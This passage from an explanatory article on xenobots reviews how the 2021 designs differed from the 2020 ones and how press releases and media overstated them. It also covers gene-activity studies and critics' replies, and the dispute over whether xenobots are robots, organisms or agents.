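Other researchers' summaries of the work can blur the different meanings of memory. Damiano, Fleres and colleagues (2026), in *Wetware network-based AI*, included "environmental memory" in a list of xenobot behaviours that emerge as the tissue develops, "rather than from designed control architectures". Their article is a theoretical proposal for building thinking systems from chemical networks. It cites earlier publications for the list and reports no new xenobot experiment. They probably meant the light experiment, since their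 article appeared in January 2026, two months before the preprint on ATP and embryo extract. But the xenobot team designed the light record, which did not emerge from development. They injected the instructions for a coral protein into the embryo, and an untreated xenobot would have swum through the violet light without turning red.

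## What was new, and how was it reported and disputed?

The 2021 paper changed how xenobots form and what moves them, and it added the record of light.

| | 2020 designs | 2021 xenobots |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Blackiston layered skin and heart tissue and carved it by hand | One cut piece of animal cap closes into a ball |
| Motor | Heart muscle, with cilia suppressed | Cilia |
| Speed | No measured speed in the paper's main text | Over 100 micrometres a second at best |
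| Life span without food | About a week, or "days or weeks" | 9 to 10 days |
| Recording | None | One bit: whether enough violet light reached the xenobot |
| Role of the computer | Designed the bodies | Simulated swarms, but designed none of the living bodies |

Healing and particle gathering are not in the table because the 2020 designs did both. Kriegman and colleagues had described constructs that closed their own cuts and groups that collected debris over 24 hours. They had also let some constructs keep their cilia, and these moved about, often becoming entangled with their neighbours, then separating and becoming entangled with others. In 2021 the team used cilia for propulsion, timed the healing and tracked individual swimmers for hours.

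The 2021 work used a much easier method than the 2020 work, measured movement more closely and added a molecular record of light. But in 2020 the team had designed a body, predicted which way it would move and checked the prediction in living tissue. They had no comparable design to test in the swimming balls.

### The "Xenobots 2.0" release

The universities presented the paper as an upgrade, "Xenobots 2.0". The University of Vermont wrote that the new xenobots assemble a body "from single cells", but the cells of a cut-out cap never separate. Loose cells would have to gather, stick together and make a new outer surface, whereas a cap already has a surface and only has to close its edges. Some of the 2020 constructs did start from separated cells, so the university nearly reversed the difference between the two generations.

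The university also claimed that the new xenobots live longer than the first ones, but later in the same text it said that both kinds survive for up to ten days on their stored food. With nutrients, it said, the new ones keep going at full speed for "many months". The paper's figure was more than 90 days. In Science News' *Frog skin cells turned themselves into living machines*, Blackiston gave a figure of over four months, but said that xenobots kept that long do strange things, such as forming balloon-like shapes.

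The new xenobots are probably faster than the 2020 designs, which the radio programme Science Friday said could "slowly wriggle" across a dish. The new ones swim at 100 micrometres a second, which is fast for a body half a millimetre wide. The university also called them "much faster and better" at tasks such as collecting garbage. That may well be true, since a faster swimmer should sweep more of the dish, but the paper reports no side-by-side trial. The 2020 groups had 24 hours to gather debris and the 2021 groups had 12, but a fair comparison would also need equal numbers of xenobots, the same particles and a common measure of the piles.

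In December 2021, The Conversation repeated some of these claims, listing self-healing and longer life among the "unexpected new properties" of the 2021 xenobots, just after reporting that early xenobots had lived for up to ten days. Healing was not new, and ten days is also the upper end of the lifespan range for the 2021 xenobots.

In the same release, Levin said that the cells build a body "quite distinct from their default", which he took to be a frog. But animal cap cells would never have made a whole frog, and on their own they make skin. If "default" means what the isolated tissue does without added signals, the swimming ball is the default. Two years later, Levin used the word that way when he defined a xenobot as what frog skin cells form "as a default" once they no longer receive the embryo's instructions.

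### Quanta Magazine and its commentators

Quanta Magazine undercounted the cells and overlooked the experimenter's part in making xenobots. It also wrote that xenobots sharing a dish "act like a community" and respond to one another. As an example, Levin said that if someone pinches one of three xenobots sitting in a row, a pulse of calcium appears in it and, within seconds, in the other two. He interpreted this as a chemical warning that travels through the water.

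Quanta did not report the number of trials or the distance between the xenobots. The distance matters because a small molecule diffuses only about a tenth of a millimetre through still water in ten seconds. Across a wider gap, currents from the cilia would have to carry it. A pinch also jolts the water, which might trigger calcium activity in the neighbours without any chemical signal. If the signal is real, it shows that cells in one xenobot can react to damage in another, but not that xenobots form a community. In the 2021 team's simulation, bodies that could not detect one another still gathered debris.

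Levin also told Quanta that xenobots circle particles and turn corners in a maze without bumping into anything. But many xenobots swim in circles anyway, so some will circle a particle by chance. Showing that the particle affects their path would require comparing the paths of the same xenobots with and without it.

Two of the outside scientists Quanta interviewed were enthusiastic. Eva Jablonka, an evolutionary biologist at Tel Aviv University, called xenobots a new type of creature, "defined by what it does" rather than by its ancestry. She suspected that they show the most basic way sticky animal cells organise themselves, and so might help explain how multicellular life began. Ricard Solé, who studies complex systems at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, said the experiments offer a new way to study development.

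Jablonka expected human cells to behave the same way. The swimming balls that Bhattaram and colleagues later grew from human airway cells partly support her prediction, though airway cells also have cilia in the body. She also guessed that developmental biologists would wonder why they had never done such a simple experiment. Solé suspected that some had seen something similar and taken it for a mistake. Both underestimated how much embryologists had already published on ciliated balls of frog skin.

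Christoph Adami, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, questioned Levin's description of cells deciding what to build. He suggested that the cilia might instead be an automatic response to the mechanical forces on a free clump of cells, and said that tracking changes in gene activity might help to settle the question. He also doubted the proposed uses. In his view, the team had not shown that anyone could design or program xenobots, or that the cells did anything abnormal for tissue released from its usual constraints.

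Levin answered with an earlier experiment in which his group had scrambled the positions of tadpoles' facial organs. The organs still moved into place as the tadpoles became frogs, and he took this as evidence that groups of cells store a target shape. But the tadpoles were rebuilding a face that is normal for their species. A xenobot has no such established shape to return to, so the experiment cannot show that its cells chose to become a swimmer.

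### What gene activity showed

Four years later, Pai and colleagues supplied the kind of data Adami had asked for. They compared seven-day-old xenobots with whole embryos of the same age, using three samples of each. Each xenobot sample combined RNA from 50 individuals, and each embryo sample from ten. Of 28,009 transcripts (RNA copies of genes), 1,962 were more than four times as abundant in the xenobots as in the embryos, and 5,053 were less than a quarter as abundant.

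Most of that difference could arise without any change in how the cells behave. A xenobot lacks muscle, gut and many other tissues, so genes specific to those tissues will look switched off. Pai and colleagues therefore set aside the 5,053 genes that looked less active. The 1,962 that looked more active have the opposite problem, because the outer layer makes up only about a tenth of an embryo but the whole of a xenobot. A gene active only in skin would look about ten times as active in the xenobot even if each skin cell used it equally.

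To correct for this, the team removed every gene known to be active in embryonic skin, including those of multiciliated cells. They also dropped duplicates and genes without a known human counterpart, which left 537. These included genes for cilia, metabolism, stress and immune responses, and the hearing and touch genes that prompted the vibration test. They included none of the main genes for the embryo's inner layers or body axes, so the xenobots were apparently not rebuilding the missing parts of a frog.

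The correction relied on a list of skin genes from much younger embryos, because no suitable data existed for the right age. It would therefore have missed skin genes that switch on later and counted them as special to xenobots. Pai and colleagues reply that the skin's cell types have already formed by the younger stage. Still, genes for cilia remained prominent even after the team removed the genes of multiciliated cells. The higher density of these cells in xenobots might explain that, but so might an incomplete list. Comparing xenobots with skin peeled from embryos of the same age would help to show which explanation is right.

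Some of the team's interpretations go well beyond their gene counts. Other researchers had found genes that switch on in human tissue after death, and these made up 3.5 per cent of the xenobot list, compared with 1.6 per cent of ordinary skin genes. Pai and colleagues suggested that the cells may have experienced the making of the xenobot as the death of the embryo. But 3.5 per cent of the 537 genes on the xenobot list is only about 19, and most of those are involved in immune activation, the stress response and insulin signalling. Cutting out a piece of tissue could plausibly switch on many of them without the cells registering a death.

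The team also proposed that xenobots vary so much because their cells explore different patterns of gene activity to adapt. Since each sample mixed 50 xenobots, differences between individuals should largely have averaged out. Differences between batches, such as in parentage or handling, are at least as likely to have caused the variation.

The study only partly answers Adami. It shows that gene activity in a xenobot differs from that in an embryo, and that the xenobots' salt solution is not the reason, because only six of about 24,500 transcripts changed markedly when the team raised embryos in the same solution. But the team did not vary the mechanical forces on the tissue, and they sampled it at only one age, after the cilia had grown. Researchers could test Adami's idea by holding some caps flat, letting others round up, and measuring gene activity in both repeatedly as the cilia appear.

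The evidence that xenobots can be programmed has improved a little. In *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (2026), Le, Blackiston and colleagues reanalysed 155 recordings of xenobots that had received a single electrical pulse. Long pulses stopped them, while short ones left them moving, sometimes faster. The length of the pulse did not affect which way they turned or whether a resting xenobot started moving. The team used these results to build an interface that accepts written instructions for three behaviours and rejects instructions for behaviours that a pulse cannot produce.

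### Animal caps under a new name

Developmental biologists, largely on social media, questioned whether xenobots were new at all. Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* reported that some considered them, at best, "animal caps rebranded for the sake of hype". Embryologists had already worked with animal caps, and had long studied the cilia of frog embryo skin, as König and Hausen did in 1993.

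*Mucociliary Epithelial Organoids from Xenopus Embryonic Cells* (Kim, 2020), a close precedent published eight months before the xenobot paper, described how to make balls of frog skin. The experimenter cuts out an animal cap, peels off its outer layer and collects the deeper cells in a coated tube. The cells clump within an hour and form a sphere within two or three hours. New skin grows over the surface, and within a day at room temperature the ball's own cilia rotate it. Kim's balls fit the phrase "from single cells" better than the xenobots do, because they start from loosened cells and have to make a new surface.

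Kim mentioned the rotation in a single line, as something to expect of a mature ball. The protocol was for studying how skin forms and what goes wrong in lung disease, so it contains no mazes, tracked paths or swarms. It does include injecting embryos with messenger RNA for fluorescent proteins, the technique the xenobot team used to add EosFP. Most of the methods and materials in the 2021 paper were therefore already familiar. The team's contribution was to treat the moving ball as a machine, measure what it could do and give it a record of light that someone could read after it had swum freely.

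Kim's work also lends some support to Adami by making a mechanical explanation more plausible. It describes the growth of new skin on these balls as driven by tissue mechanics, although that finding concerns the covering layer and its mucus-producing cells, not the cilia.

In their 2023 essay, Blackiston and colleagues each replied to the critics separately. Blackiston conceded most of their points about the biology. He agreed that the simplest xenobots are spherical animal caps, noted that the 2021 paper had acknowledged this, and wrote that he would not claim to have discovered anything "new or unexpected in the system". Pai and colleagues conceded much the same in 2025, writing that earlier studies of gene activity had followed animal caps as they turned into the same moving constructs.

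Blackiston argues in defence that the advance lies in using tissue as a building material. The team can combine muscle and cilia, leave a construct round or carve it, and place tissues where a design calls for them. He sees the plain ball as one end of that range, useful for measuring speed and life span. This is a good defence of the research programme but a weaker one of the 2021 paper, whose living xenobots are mostly plain. He also proposed that researchers call a construct a "biomachine" only if someone designed its movement or used it for a human purpose, and otherwise call an unmodified cap an animal cap. A ball that merely swims would then be an animal cap, though one that sweeps up particles for an experimenter might qualify as a biomachine.

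Levin defended the biology, arguing that removing the rest of the embryo reveals what skin cells do when other tissues no longer constrain them. The cells could have died, spread into a flat layer or moved apart, but they formed a moving body that natural selection had never favoured. He wrote that nobody could have worked this out from first principles or from the genome.

Previous experiments had already shown what a cap becomes, though, so an embryologist did not need to work from first principles. Selection had also favoured each of the abilities involved, since frog skin has to close wounds and move water. Kriegman noted in the same essay that early tadpoles glide in the same way and at the same speed as the explanted tissue. Levin accepted that known features such as cilia and adhesion proteins explain the xenobots' abilities after the fact, and he invited readers to register predictions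 of what else such cells will do. That would be a fair test of his view, because a surprising result is stronger evidence when experts have said in advance what they expect.

### Robot, organism or neither

The argument over names began within days of the 2021 paper. Evans, in *But then people argue, what's life?*, interviewed Kriegman just after he had argued on Twitter with biologists who objected to "robot". He told her that a xenobot is a robot because it does useful work, or at least the rudiments of it. Blackiston based his answer on how he builds them, from cells that serve as sensors, motors and scaffolds. By 2023 Kriegman had moved closer to Blackiston's view, writing that parts of animals are not robots but become artificial ones when people combine and shape them to produce a desired behaviour. A cap of tissue that rounds up on its own fits this definition poorly.

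In their essay, Blackiston, Kriegman, Bongard and Levin could not agree on "xenobot" either. Blackiston avoids it as non-technical. He points out that the team did not use it in the 2020 paper and left it out of their third paper after criticism. Kriegman treats it as another name for "reconfigurable organism", the team's formal term. Bongard defines it as a set of paths through the forms that frog cells can settle into, and Levin defines it as a "proto-organism".

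They differ more sharply over whether xenobots are organisms. Blackiston wrote that they are not, by any definition. Levin told Quanta that they absolutely are, because they have clear boundaries and pursue goals collectively, and Jablonka agreed. Quanta noted that xenobots presumably cannot reproduce, but neither can mules, and Jablonka thought a xenobot might be induced to split into two small ones. Eight months later the team announced that xenobots could self-replicate, based on the cell piles that Brown described.

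As evidence that xenobots have a boundary, Levin pointed out that those that bump together may stick for a while but do not merge. Young balls of the same kind of tissue do merge, which is why Kim warned experimenters to keep five-hour-old balls apart. The human airway balls stopped fusing once they had beating cilia. A finished skin and a coat of cilia may be enough to keep two xenobots separate.

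The team disagreed most about whether xenobots have any cognition. Blackiston complained that several periodicals had credited them with some degree of it, or had written that the cells invent new behaviours by themselves. He wrote that, as the person who had built every living design, he could say the data did not support this. He had taken his name off several articles that misrepresented the findings, and he asked Pioneer Works not to use words such as "think", "goal" and "intelligence". Levin wrote of studying the xenobots' "unconventional intelligence", though he added that nobody had yet made claims about how much agency they have.

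Levin had used some of the language that Blackiston disliked in Quanta's interview, so it did not come only from journalists. John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, similarly criticized the self-replication announcement, saying the team was partly responsible for exaggerated headlines because it had used terms loosely.

Reporters were sometimes more careful than the scientists' own universities. Science News wrote in 2021 that it was not clear what jobs xenobots might do, "if any". That December, the stem-cell blog post *Xenobots* (2021) left open whether they were a breakthrough or hype and called for more data. It also disputed the claim that they are safer than ordinary machines, because a patient's immune system would probably treat frog cells as foreign. In 2023, Kriegman acknowledged that the team had described xenobots cleaning up the environment, delivering medicine and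 fighting cancer, but wrote that they are "not yet useful" and "cannot solve any problems at all". He thought their value for now was in making people think differently about robots.

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, suggest a separate category, "neomachines", for which xenobots are candidates, rather than simply calling them organisms, robots or agents. They also treat xenobots as a hard test for theories of agency. Part of their argument is that xenobots have two kinds of purpose. Their cells close wounds and keep the tissue alive, as the parts of an organism do, but the researchers gave them the job of gathering debris, as a user gives a hammer its purpose.

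López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve "agency" for systems that adjust how they deal with their surroundings in anticipation of what may happen. Swimming along a path fixed by the arrangement of the cilia does not meet that condition. Changing course while a dish vibrates does not meet it either, because it is a reaction to something already happening.
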